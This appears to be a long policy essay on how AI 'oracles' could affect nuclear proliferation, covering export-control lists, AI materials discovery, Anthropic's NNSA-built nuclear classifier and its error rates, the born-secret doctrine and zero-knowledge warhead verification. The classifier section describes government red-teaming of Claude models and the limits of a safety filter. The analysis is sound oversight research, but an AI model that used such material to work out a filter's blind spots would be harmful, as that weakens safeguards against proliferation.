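Control lists offer a rough check on other requests, because officials have already considered whether the listed items could help a weapons programme. In the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a code letter beside an entry shows which international group it came from, such as N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list or W for Wassenaar. The lists cover only technology that officials know about, so they are a better guide to improvements in existing products than to unexpected developments.

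Better solar cells hardly affect any of the six barriers. Wassenaar's list covers solar cells only if they are efficient and qualified for use in space. Cheap solar power would do little for a secret centrifuge plant, because the plant needs relatively little electricity. The nearest overlap is in inverters, the electronics that connect panels to the grid. Many newer inverters use silicon carbide chips, and the UK list (under the letter W) controls technology for making the silicon carbide wafers. An oracle could improve the solar cell without giving any information about the wafers.

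Requests about cheap grid storage are just as easy to approve, since it does not need the lightweight battery cells that armies want and that China's suspended export rules cover. Some forms of storage, such as pumping water uphill or heating bricks, would be useless in a weapon.

Geothermal drilling is slightly connected to detection, because states sometimes put secret plants underground, as Iran did at Fordow. But a geothermal well is deep and narrow, while an enrichment plant needs wide tunnels, so a better geothermal drill would not help much in building a hidden plant. Some new drilling methods do use sensitive components. Quaise Energy, an American start-up, vaporises rock with waves from a gyrotron, a powerful vacuum tube that fusion researchers use to heat plasma. The UK list controls technology for high-frequency vacuum devices, which seems to cover gyrotrons, again under the letter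 W. An operator could freely answer questions about wells, rock and drill bits, and leave questions about the tube to companies that already deal with export licences.

Requests about practical superconductors need more thought. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but the ones in use today must be kept very cold. One that worked at room temperature would reduce losses in power lines and make powerful magnets cheaper, including those for fusion.

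Superconductors have a nuclear connection through their use in magnets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) list goods that could make a "major contribution" to nuclear explosives, including certain superconducting electromagnets for separating uranium isotopes. But separation with magnets is a laborious 1940s method that Iraq revived, and it has never displaced centrifuges. A new superconductor would therefore affect the material barrier only by improving one component of an unattractive method.

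Stronger fibres and steels have the most direct nuclear connection of the five. They would improve wind turbines, aircraft and hydrogen tanks, but enrichment centrifuges also need unusually strong materials because they spin so fast. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists some fibres and steels for that reason. A better material could make enrichment equipment easier to build, and so indirectly make enriched uranium easier to obtain.

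If the new fibre or steel could only be made in a specialised plant, export licensing could still control its sale. Licensing would fail if an oracle published a recipe that ordinary mills could follow. An operator could reduce this risk by having the oracle design a material for a particular product. A turbine blade, for example, has to be cheap and survive decades of bending and bad weather, and the best material for it may be a poor choice for a centrifuge.

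### What AI materials discovery already produces

AI systems already handle narrow versions of these requests. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers described MatterGen in *Nature*, a model that starts with a random arrangement of atoms and refines it step by step into a crystal. Users can steer it towards a chosen property, such as stiffness or magnetism. A partner laboratory made one of the materials it proposed for a particular stiffness, and the measured value was within 20 percent of the target.

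The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that this supposedly new compound matched one reported in 1972 that was in the model's training data. The experiment was therefore better evidence that MatterGen could find a material to fit a specification than that it could discover a new one.

Laboratories still have to make and test the candidate materials from such models, and companies are trying to automate that work too. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for a robotic materials laboratory in Britain, with superconductors as an early target. Periodic Labs, an American start-up that raised $300 million in 2025, has similar aims.

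MatterGen users specify a property and do not have to give a purpose. An aircraft designer and a centrifuge designer seeking a light, strong material could enter similar numbers. Operators could compare each request with the performance thresholds in export-control lists and question the user only when a request exceeded one. Most requests for solar materials or battery electrodes would pass immediately.

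### Tools that make everything easier to build

The same check would not work for a general automated factory that could turn almost any digital design into a finished product with few workers. Such a factory would lower the equipment barrier, because a state could make parts it now has to import. The state would also need fewer skilled machinists and a smaller organisation, and fewer suppliers and employees would know enough to report a secret project. A washing-machine company would want most of these advantages too. The Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) noted the same problem with 3D printing, whose useful qualities could also help people evade export controls.

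Control lists name particular goods, and the UK list has no entry for a general-purpose factory. Many of its entries for information cover only "required" technology, defined as the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels" of a listed item. Instructions for building a listed machine would meet that definition, but advice on coordinating robots or spotting a worn tool would not, because it improves almost every product. The definition is sensible, since governments would otherwise have to license most of engineering, but it leaves the most general advances uncontrolled.

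These cases suggest that overlap with weapons work is easier to handle when an advance is aimed at one device. A reviewer can check for overlap, and in these cases any overlap was usually confined to one component or material. An advance that makes everything easier to build also makes weapons equipment easier to build, and the reviewer has no particular component to withhold.

3D printing is a partial exception because governments eventually required licences for the more capable printers, even though they are general-purpose tools. Licensing works as long as only a few companies can make those machines. If an oracle explained how to build an equally good printer from ordinary parts, the licences would lose most of their effect.

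States with access to uranium but little advanced industry would gain the most from an automated factory. Inspectors could still track the uranium, but they would have less time to respond if the factory could make centrifuges. A small group would gain much less in nuclear work because it would still have no fissile material, but it could make conventional weapons more easily.

### Better tools for inspectors too

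General advances also help the people who look for secret weapons programmes. An automated factory could make satellites, cameras and radiation detectors as easily as centrifuges. Better solar cells and batteries could power monitoring stations in remote places. US laboratories have built superconducting detectors that measure the gamma rays from plutonium more precisely than ordinary instruments can. The governments that do most to prevent proliferation are mostly rich, so they would often be the first to use such tools. An operator that held back general progress might therefore weaken these governments more than the states they are watching.

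This argument is strongest for satellites and other equipment that governments can use without permission. It is weaker for inspections, because better instruments don't help at sites that inspectors cannot enter, as in Iran. A state can start using a new machine in its own workshops immediately, while the IAEA has to test a new instrument, pay for it and agree with the host country on how to use it. Better analysis of trade records also wouldn't help if a state no longer needed to buy parts abroad, because there would be no such purchases to find.

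Refusing every question about manufacturing would have serious drawbacks and achieve little, because companies all over the world are already automating their factories. An operator could instead start with questions about detectors and monitoring, so that inspectors have better tools before the most capable factories spread. Volpe and Kroenig also called for technical fixes in the printers, and one possibility is a machine that records everything it makes. Such records would help police investigate a criminal group that used somebody else's factory, but a government could turn off the recording in its own factories.

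## Filtering nuclear questions today: the Anthropic and NNSA classifier

AI companies already have to decide which nuclear questions their models should answer. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had worked with NNSA and the US national laboratories to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics. A classifier is an AI system that sorts content into categories, as a spam filter does. This one labels a conversation as benign or concerning.

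### Building a filter from an unclassified list

NNSA staff began testing Claude models for proliferation risks in April 2024. Working in a secure environment, they red-teamed the models, meaning they deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive. As a result, the public doesn't know how much help the model could have given without the later filter, though it does know how the filter scored in a test.

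After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

Checking the classifier was harder because NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts. Anthropic took examples from NNSA, generated several hundred more, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

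Anthropic then began running the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other monitoring.

### What the scores can support

The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labelled the other 5.2 percent of harmful conversations as benign.

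These figures are enough to estimate how many of the test prompts were concerning. If the classifier made no false alarms, all its errors were misses. The misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the concerning ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were concerning. Of the roughly 300 prompts, about 220 were therefore concerning and only about 80 were benign.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 3.7 percent, the chance of seeing none in 80 tries would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3.7 percent. This assumes that the synthetic test prompts resembled real questions, which they may not have.

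The false-alarm rate matters so much because harmful requests are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects and that ten of those are attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier with the reported detection rate would catch nine or ten of them. The number of innocent conversations it also flagged would depend on the false-alarm rate:

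| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | About 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 1 percent | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01 percent | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |

With a 1 percent false alarm rate, reviewers would have to read about a thousand innocent conversations for every concerning one. To show that the rate was as low as 0.01 percent, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 benign prompts and get no false alarms.

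The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds to the flag. If a flag only sends the conversation for review, the user may never notice. If it blocks the answer, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be a nuisance for people who work in the field. A reactor engineer who had 100 innocent conversations would have a 63 percent chance of at least one refusal, if the errors occurred at random.

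### False alarms in real use

Anthropic reports that the classifier raised false alarms in real conversations when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations and reviews them together, had more context and correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

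Using two stages is a sensible way to reduce false positives. If the second stage cleared 99 percent of the 10,000 innocent conversations in the example, reviewers would have only 100 left to check. But if it also mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the real attempts flagged by the first stage, the combined detection rate would fall from 94.8 to about 90 percent.

In Anthropic's best example of success, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own red teamers had sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the testers were not writing for that filter, but a company's testers may not ask what a weapons engineer would ask. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations, and the detection rate may be impossible to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

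### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told WIRED in October 2025 that the effort rested on weak evidence. She argued that if the model had not been trained on sensitive nuclear material, NNSA's testers could have learned little from it, whatever they asked. Their results would then reflect gaps in its training data, and a classifier based on those results and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of what nuclear specialists mean by safeguarding. She also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to sensitive national security information.

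Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to prepare for future risks. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that today's models know too little to be dangerous, because a company that waited until its model could help design a weapon would be building the filter too late.

Khlaaf's point about evidence is mostly right, and the reply does not address it. The test prompts grew out of NNSA's own examples, so a high score shows that the classifier follows the agency's idea of a concerning conversation, but not that this idea is complete. On the other hand, NNSA's staff know far more about weapons than any model they tested, so their list could cover subjects on which Claude could not give useful answers. Outsiders cannot judge how much the staff had to leave out to keep the list unclassified.

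Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the danger more seriously than Khlaaf did, but he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it meant to address. That detail would help because a filter designed to stop a lone amateur might be of little use against a state's engineers. But the industry has reasons to be careful about publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a joint project of the leading developers, releases its work only after expert review because publications on this subject can create information and attention hazards.

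### How developers rank nuclear risk

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Forum, but most developers treat nuclear weapons as a lower priority than biological ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the 2025 versions of several of these policies, which differ on nuclear risk. OpenAI's April 2025 policy put nuclear and radiological risks among the subjects the company studies, outside the main categories for which it sets formal thresholds. Google DeepMind's policy covered nuclear weapons together with chemical, biological and radiological ones. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

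Anthropic's documents show a similar ranking. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports detailed tests on biology and chemistry but has no section on nuclear weapons. Anthropic covers nuclear threats in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet a California transparency law.

Putting biological risk ahead of nuclear risk is justified because fissile material is hard to get, while the ingredients for a dangerous pathogen may be easier to get. This reasoning applies best to small groups, and Anthropic's tests of biological risk provide little evidence about what a state that already enriches uranium could learn.

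Under the fourth of the Asilomar Principles, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 experts in April 2026, developers should assess new capabilities before release and consider whether they lower practical barriers to proliferation. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) also want companies to support stronger oversight as the risks increase. In an accompanying article, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a standing forum where developers and security experts would decide together which capabilities need limits. They argue that companies usually notice a new capability first but need weapons experts to tell them whether it matters.

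Cooperation of that kind can break down for unrelated reasons. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September a federal appeals court let the Pentagon continue to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, although a judge in California had found a parallel designation unlawful (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

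It is not publicly clear whether NNSA still tests Claude or updates the indicators. The classifier can run without the agency, but the indicators will become less useful as models improve if nobody with a clearance revises them. No law requires Anthropic or NNSA to continue the collaboration.

### The born secret doctrine

Anthropic's arrangement with NNSA is voluntary, but the secrecy rules of the US Atomic Energy Act might apply to what a model writes. The act's category of "Restricted Data" covers information about nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, unless the government has declassified it. Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

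The main court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had put it together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the collection could be secret and dangerous even if each fact was public.

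Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let a reader build a bomb at home. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* printed the article. No higher court has decided whether the government can constitutionally ban private citizens from publishing ideas they worked out for themselves.

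The act seems to cover information that an AI derives unaided, because it defines the data by subject and does not require a human author or a leak from a government file. The Department of Energy has also used its powers on private work, as when it classified parts of the SILEX process in 2001. The government's argument about collections of public facts would apply even more strongly to an oracle than to Morland, since an oracle could combine thousands of public papers.

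Enforcement would be harder. The act's criminal penalties for disclosure apply to people who intend to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or who have reason to believe the information will be used that way. A company without cleared staff might not know that its model had produced anything secret, and asking the government about each doubtful answer would be slow. The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects the answer as speech, and courts have not settled how far it protects AI output.

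The doctrine would probably give the government a strong basis for stopping an American company from publishing a weapons design that officials already knew about. It would be much less useful against an answer that no official had seen, and it would not bind an operator abroad. Suing can also make matters worse. When the US government sued *The Progressive*, it created an attention hazard by showing every other interested government that Morland's article was worth reading.

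### When the answer is new science

Both NNSA's indicators and the government's secrecy reviews depend on experts recognising something they already know. A list of nuclear risk indicators written in 1937 would not have included splitting uranium, because chemists discovered fission the following year. Similarly, the classifier compares conversations with the concerns NNSA's staff had in 2025, and a new principle for separating isotopes might match none of them.

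One Anthropic threshold comes closer to this problem. The company's September system card describes a threat from AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and lists energy and weapons development among the fields where that would be dangerous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because it had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress and could not replace its researchers. Both criteria concern AI research, so they are weak evidence of what a model could discover in physics.

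Two months later an internal Claude model found new results in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had outside experts review the work and published four papers on 30 November 2026. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The experts' report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026), found that the attack did not break the two main US standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to codes that resist quantum computers. Three days after the release, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

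A company could similarly hold back a surprising result in nuclear physics until specialists had judged it. Reviewers would catch some dangers that a list of indicators would miss, because they can think about what a new idea makes possible. This approach would also suit an oracle better than a chatbot, since an operator could reasonably delay a few major discoveries but not millions of ordinary conversations.

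The comparison with cryptography has limits. Many good cryptographers work in the open, while the people best able to judge a weapons risk hold clearances and could not publish their reasons. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but reviewers might be unable to tell whether a new enrichment method worked until someone built it. Cryptographers can respond to a published attack by replacing the code, but governments could not replace uranium with something safer if a new method made fissile material easier to produce. They could strengthen inspections and export controls.

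In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch codes faster because of separate discoveries about cryptography now in use, which experts had decided not to publish, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The officials gave people a reason to act without explaining the attack, but they also revealed to attackers that there was something to find. The warning was probably worth that risk, because anyone who runs a computer system can act on it. If the discovery were an easier way to enrich uranium, the public would have nothing to switch to, so a private warning to inspectors and a few governments would make more sense, even though it might leak.

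## Defensive answers: verifying a warhead without learning its design

Filters like Anthropic's block dangerous answers. An operator could also prioritize answers that would make nuclear weapons easier to count, guard or get rid of. Bostrom described the general policy in 2002 and called it differential technological development. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, which matters even if somebody eventually invents them all.

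One protective technology can confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. Three researchers proposed it in detail in 2014, and laboratories have tested several versions. It gives almost no help to anyone who wants a bomb, and governments might need it if they ever agree to dismantle warheads under inspection.

### What the inspector may not see

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to fake. The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It counted only deployed long-range weapons, leaving out short-range weapons and warheads in storage.

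A treaty that covered every warhead would require inspectors to check closed containers. A state could hand over convincing fakes for dismantling and keep the real warheads. Radiation measurements can expose a fake, but they also reveal how a genuine warhead is built, which no state will allow.

The older solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows only a green or red light. The owner fears it secretly stores the data, and the inspector fears the owner has rigged it to show green. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that a modern chip can contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to check.

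### Two cups of marbles

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston borrowed a different solution from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains their idea with two characters, Alice and Bob.

Alice has two cups and says they hold the same number of marbles. Bob wants to check, but Alice won't tell him the number. Suppose it is 37. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles and finds 100 in each. If Alice is honest, the total is always 100, whatever her secret number, so Bob learns only that the cups match.

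Suppose Alice is lying and the second cup holds 30. She could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, and hope that Bob pairs them her way. Half the time he won't, and he will count 107 and 93. If they repeat the game with freshly filled buckets, Alice's chance of escaping detection five times in a row is 1 in 32. After ten rounds it is about 1 in 1,000. If she is caught, Bob also learns part of her secret, because the wrong totals show that the cups differ by seven.

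*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) described an earlier version of the idea using ten pairs of buckets. Alice fills both buckets of each pair with the same large, random number of marbles. Bob checks nine pairs and uses the tenth for the test. If Alice has tampered with one pair, she goes undetected only if Bob picks that pair for the test, a 1 in 10 chance.

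### From marbles to neutrons

In the version that Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) published as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, the cups become warheads and the marbles become neutron counts:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a missile on active duty. It is probably genuine, because a state would hardly rely on a missile with a fake warhead.
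2. In private, the owner measures how many neutrons get through a warhead of this type to each of many small detectors. The owner then preloads two sets of detectors with whatever each one needs to reach an agreed total.
3. The owner presents the reference warhead and the item to be checked, both hidden from view. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which.
4. A source sends the same number of neutrons through each object.
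5. Both sides read the detectors. If the objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.
6. They repeat the test, from other angles if the inspector wishes, until the inspector is satisfied.

The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

Random variation in the counts could still reveal the secret. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles and 500 neutrons register behind a certain part of the warhead. If the owner could preload exactly 700 bubbles, only the other 500 would vary from test to test. For counts like these, the variance equals the average count, so an inspector who saw enough tests would measure a variance of 500 and learn the secret number. The owner therefore makes the preload with neutrons too. This adds a variance of 700, which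 brings the total variance to 1,200, the same as with nothing in the beam.

The method proves only that two objects are the same. If the reference warhead were a fake, every matching fake would pass, so inspectors need to choose the reference themselves and monitor it.

### The test with metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of the method at Princeton. The stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors behind it. The team tested one matching pattern and four fakes, repeating each test ten times and adding up the counts to reach an agreed total of about 1,200.

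With the matching pattern, the counts varied around the agreed total about as much as chance predicts, which is consistent with an inspector learning nothing. The team clearly detected three of the four fakes: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence against the fourth, which had aluminium in place of one steel cube, was weaker, because a genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time. Inspectors who rejected every object with at least that much deviation would wrongly reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine warheads, unless they repeated the test.

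The experiment was a good check of the principle but an easy one. The cubes contained no nuclear material, and the researchers used one viewing angle and one neutron energy. They had to correct for detectors that differed in sensitivity by a few percent and for bubbles that hid one another in the photographs.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often cheating would succeed when an owner presents several items at once. With ten items and a 10 percent chance that the inspector misses any given mismatch, the best cheating strategy succeeds 19 percent of the time. The cheater has a 1 in 10 chance of a lucky assignment and, failing that, a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector misses the mismatch. Repeating the test once would cut the cheater's chance of success to about 4 percent if the two rounds were independent.

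### Tests on nuclear material

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed an alternative that uses slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The owner adds a masking foil of secret thickness, so the inspector measures only the combined effect of foil and warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that the method could detect differences in isotopes and shape.

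In 2026 Kowitt and colleagues used it on real highly enriched uranium, with a HALEU foil as the mask. They replaced the computer with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray. The circuit counts neutrons only in two agreed energy ranges. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference of about six standard errors. They have not yet tested plutonium, realistic shapes or a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong arrangement. The neutron source was also unsteady, and they based the result on the two days when it was steady.

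Sandia has come closest to testing on real warheads. Its system places two objects on opposite sides of a single detector, which sits inside a rotating mask. One half of the mask is the negative of the other, so if the objects are identical, the detector's count stays level as the mask turns. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials in which mismatched objects set off alarms about as often as the team's model predicted. In August 2025 the team took its equipment to Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US warheads. The *Final Summary Report* on Sandia's COGNIZANT detector (Marleau, 2025) says that the equipment confirmed a match and detected a mismatch in tests there on warhead-like assemblies without explosives.

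Marleau fairly criticizes the other two methods for still requiring the owner to load a secret into the equipment, as bubbles or foil, and then keep the inspector from examining it. Sandia's system contains no secret, but its procedure hides the actual counts from inspectors and shows them only whether an alarm went off, which brings back a small information barrier. Marleau also warns that saved data from many repeated measurements could reveal something about the design.

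### Why no treaty uses it

According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, consider zero-knowledge methods promising but complex and unfamiliar to negotiators. A diplomat has to explain the method to generals and a parliament, and a device that shows a green light is easier to explain than one that shows a random scatter of bubbles.

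Tracking warheads might be an easier start. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposes following each warhead with cryptographic records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working software prototype meant to prove compliance without disclosing operational details. Tracking requires no measurement of the weapons, but Mayhew and colleagues note that it does not directly prove that a declared item is a warhead.

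The larger obstacle is that nobody is negotiating a treaty. Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the meeting a missed opportunity, because the three countries have had such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. Trump had earlier turned down Putin's offer to keep observing New START's main limits while they worked out a replacement. The NPT review conference in spring 2026 also failed. A United Nations expert group on verifying disarmament should begin work in 2027.

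A perfect protocol could affect what these governments agree to if they negotiate, but it would not get them to negotiate. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, so the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. Warheads will also need closer checking as their numbers fall. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 percent of 100. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have published their own zero-knowledge scheme, so specialists on different sides are at least working on the same problem.

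An oracle could search for fake warheads that would pass a given test, or for ways that repeated measurements leak information. Finding the best fakes might require realistic warhead models, so that work should be done inside a weapons laboratory. The protocol itself can be public, and it has to be for rivals to trust it.

### Three other protective answers

In a 2022 paper on differential technology development, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished between technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. Nuclear technology offers examples of all three.

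Inspectors would benefit most from a reliable way to find undeclared plants, since safeguards work best on the plants a state admits to having. In 2023 SNO+, a physics experiment in a Canadian mine, reported evidence of antineutrinos from reactors at least 240 kilometres away. The measurement took months of data, and those reactors were hundreds of times more powerful than a small secret one might be. Enrichment plants are harder to detect because they emit no antineutrinos, and laser enrichment plants might also be small and use little power. Detection is the only barrier that can stop a determined state, and an oracle would strengthen it if it found a signal that inspectors could pick up from outside a plant.

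Replacing highly enriched uranium has the best record of the three. Hospitals use technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year, and for decades most producers made its parent isotope from highly enriched uranium. In 2010, a South African producer showed that low-enriched uranium works on a commercial scale. The United States stopped exporting highly enriched uranium for this purpose in 2022, after officials certified that the world had enough of the parent isotope made without highly enriched uranium. A large Belgian producer completed its switch in 2023.

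Research reactors are harder to convert. Fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment needs about four and a half times as much uranium as fuel at 90 percent to contain the same amount of uranium-235, and some powerful reactors have no room for it. Engineers are developing denser fuels, but none is ready yet for several American reactors. If an oracle designed a dense fuel that lasted, operators could give up highly enriched uranium without losing any research. Even if Kemp and colleagues are right that 19.75 percent is too close to weapons-usable, switching to it would be an improvement.

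Better accounting would help most at plants that handle nuclear material as liquid or powder. If such a plant processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its books could be wrong by 100 kilograms. In 2005 staff at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, discovered that about 80 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had leaked into a sealed chamber, probably over about eight months. Nobody stole anything, but the delay shows how long accounting can take to reveal a loss. More precise instruments would shorten such delays, especially in new plants designed with inspection in mind.

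### What an evader learns

Builders of secret nuclear plants can learn what to hide from a paper on detecting them. This matters less if the detection method still works against someone who has read about it. In the marble game, Bob can catch Alice cheating even though she knows every rule, because she can't predict his random choice. Unannounced inspections work for the same reason.

Some physical traces are also hard to remove. The general sampling method was publicly known by 2003, and Iran had renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop before the IAEA took samples there that year. Inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, which contradicted what Iran had declared.

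Fixed thresholds are more vulnerable to cheating because once both sides have set the limits, the owner knows exactly which substitutions will pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston made this point in 2012 about warhead tests that check only a few agreed properties. An oracle's operator could therefore publish how a detection method works but give its sensitivity and blind spots only to the IAEA, since a list of what inspectors are likely to miss would be an attention hazard.

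### Defences that unsettle deterrence

Differential technology development depends on people being able to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, but in nuclear strategy a defence can itself be dangerous. Each nuclear-armed state deters attack partly by being able to retaliate, and a rival that could block the retaliation might be tempted to strike first, or might appear to be.

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival can intercept 25. The defence would barely affect a full attack. But if the rival struck first and destroyed all but 30, it could stop most of the response. The country might therefore build more missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

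That reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defence sites each, and later to one. The United States withdrew in 2002, and in January 2025 Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome. Perry World House lists it among signs that nuclear-armed states are relying on deterrence instead of cooperation.

Supporters reply that a government has a duty to protect its people when it can. A modest defence could stop a single missile launched by mistake, or a few from a state such as North Korea, and would make nuclear blackmail harder. If arsenals ever became very small, it would also help protect everyone from a state that had secretly kept a few warheads. These are good arguments for a limited system. But rivals have to plan for the larger system it might become, and adding warheads or decoys may cost them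 less than the interceptors cost its owner.

Submarine tracking raises the same problem more sharply. Missile submarines are valuable for deterrence because an enemy cannot find them all. Sensors that could detect objects throughout the ocean would help biologists follow whales, navies guard cables and rescuers find wrecks, but they could also expose every country's missile submarines, its safest weapons, to attack. Governments that depend mainly on submarines, such as Britain's, would be the most vulnerable.

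There is also a case for tracking submarines. A navy that can follow hostile submarines can protect its shipping and fleet, and the United States tracked Soviet submarines for decades without starting a war. A disarming strike would also require finding nearly every boat at once. If a country has four at sea and a rival has an independent 90 percent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Few leaders would accept a one in three chance of retaliation. But long before tracking was that good, the fear of being found could push the country with the submarines into hasty decisions.

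Warhead verification largely avoids this problem because it shows that a weapon is real without helping anyone destroy it. The accompanying data are riskier. Mayhew and colleagues warn that detailed, current information on treaty-limited weapons can help an enemy target them, so a tracking system would have to hide locations as carefully as a zero-knowledge test hides designs.

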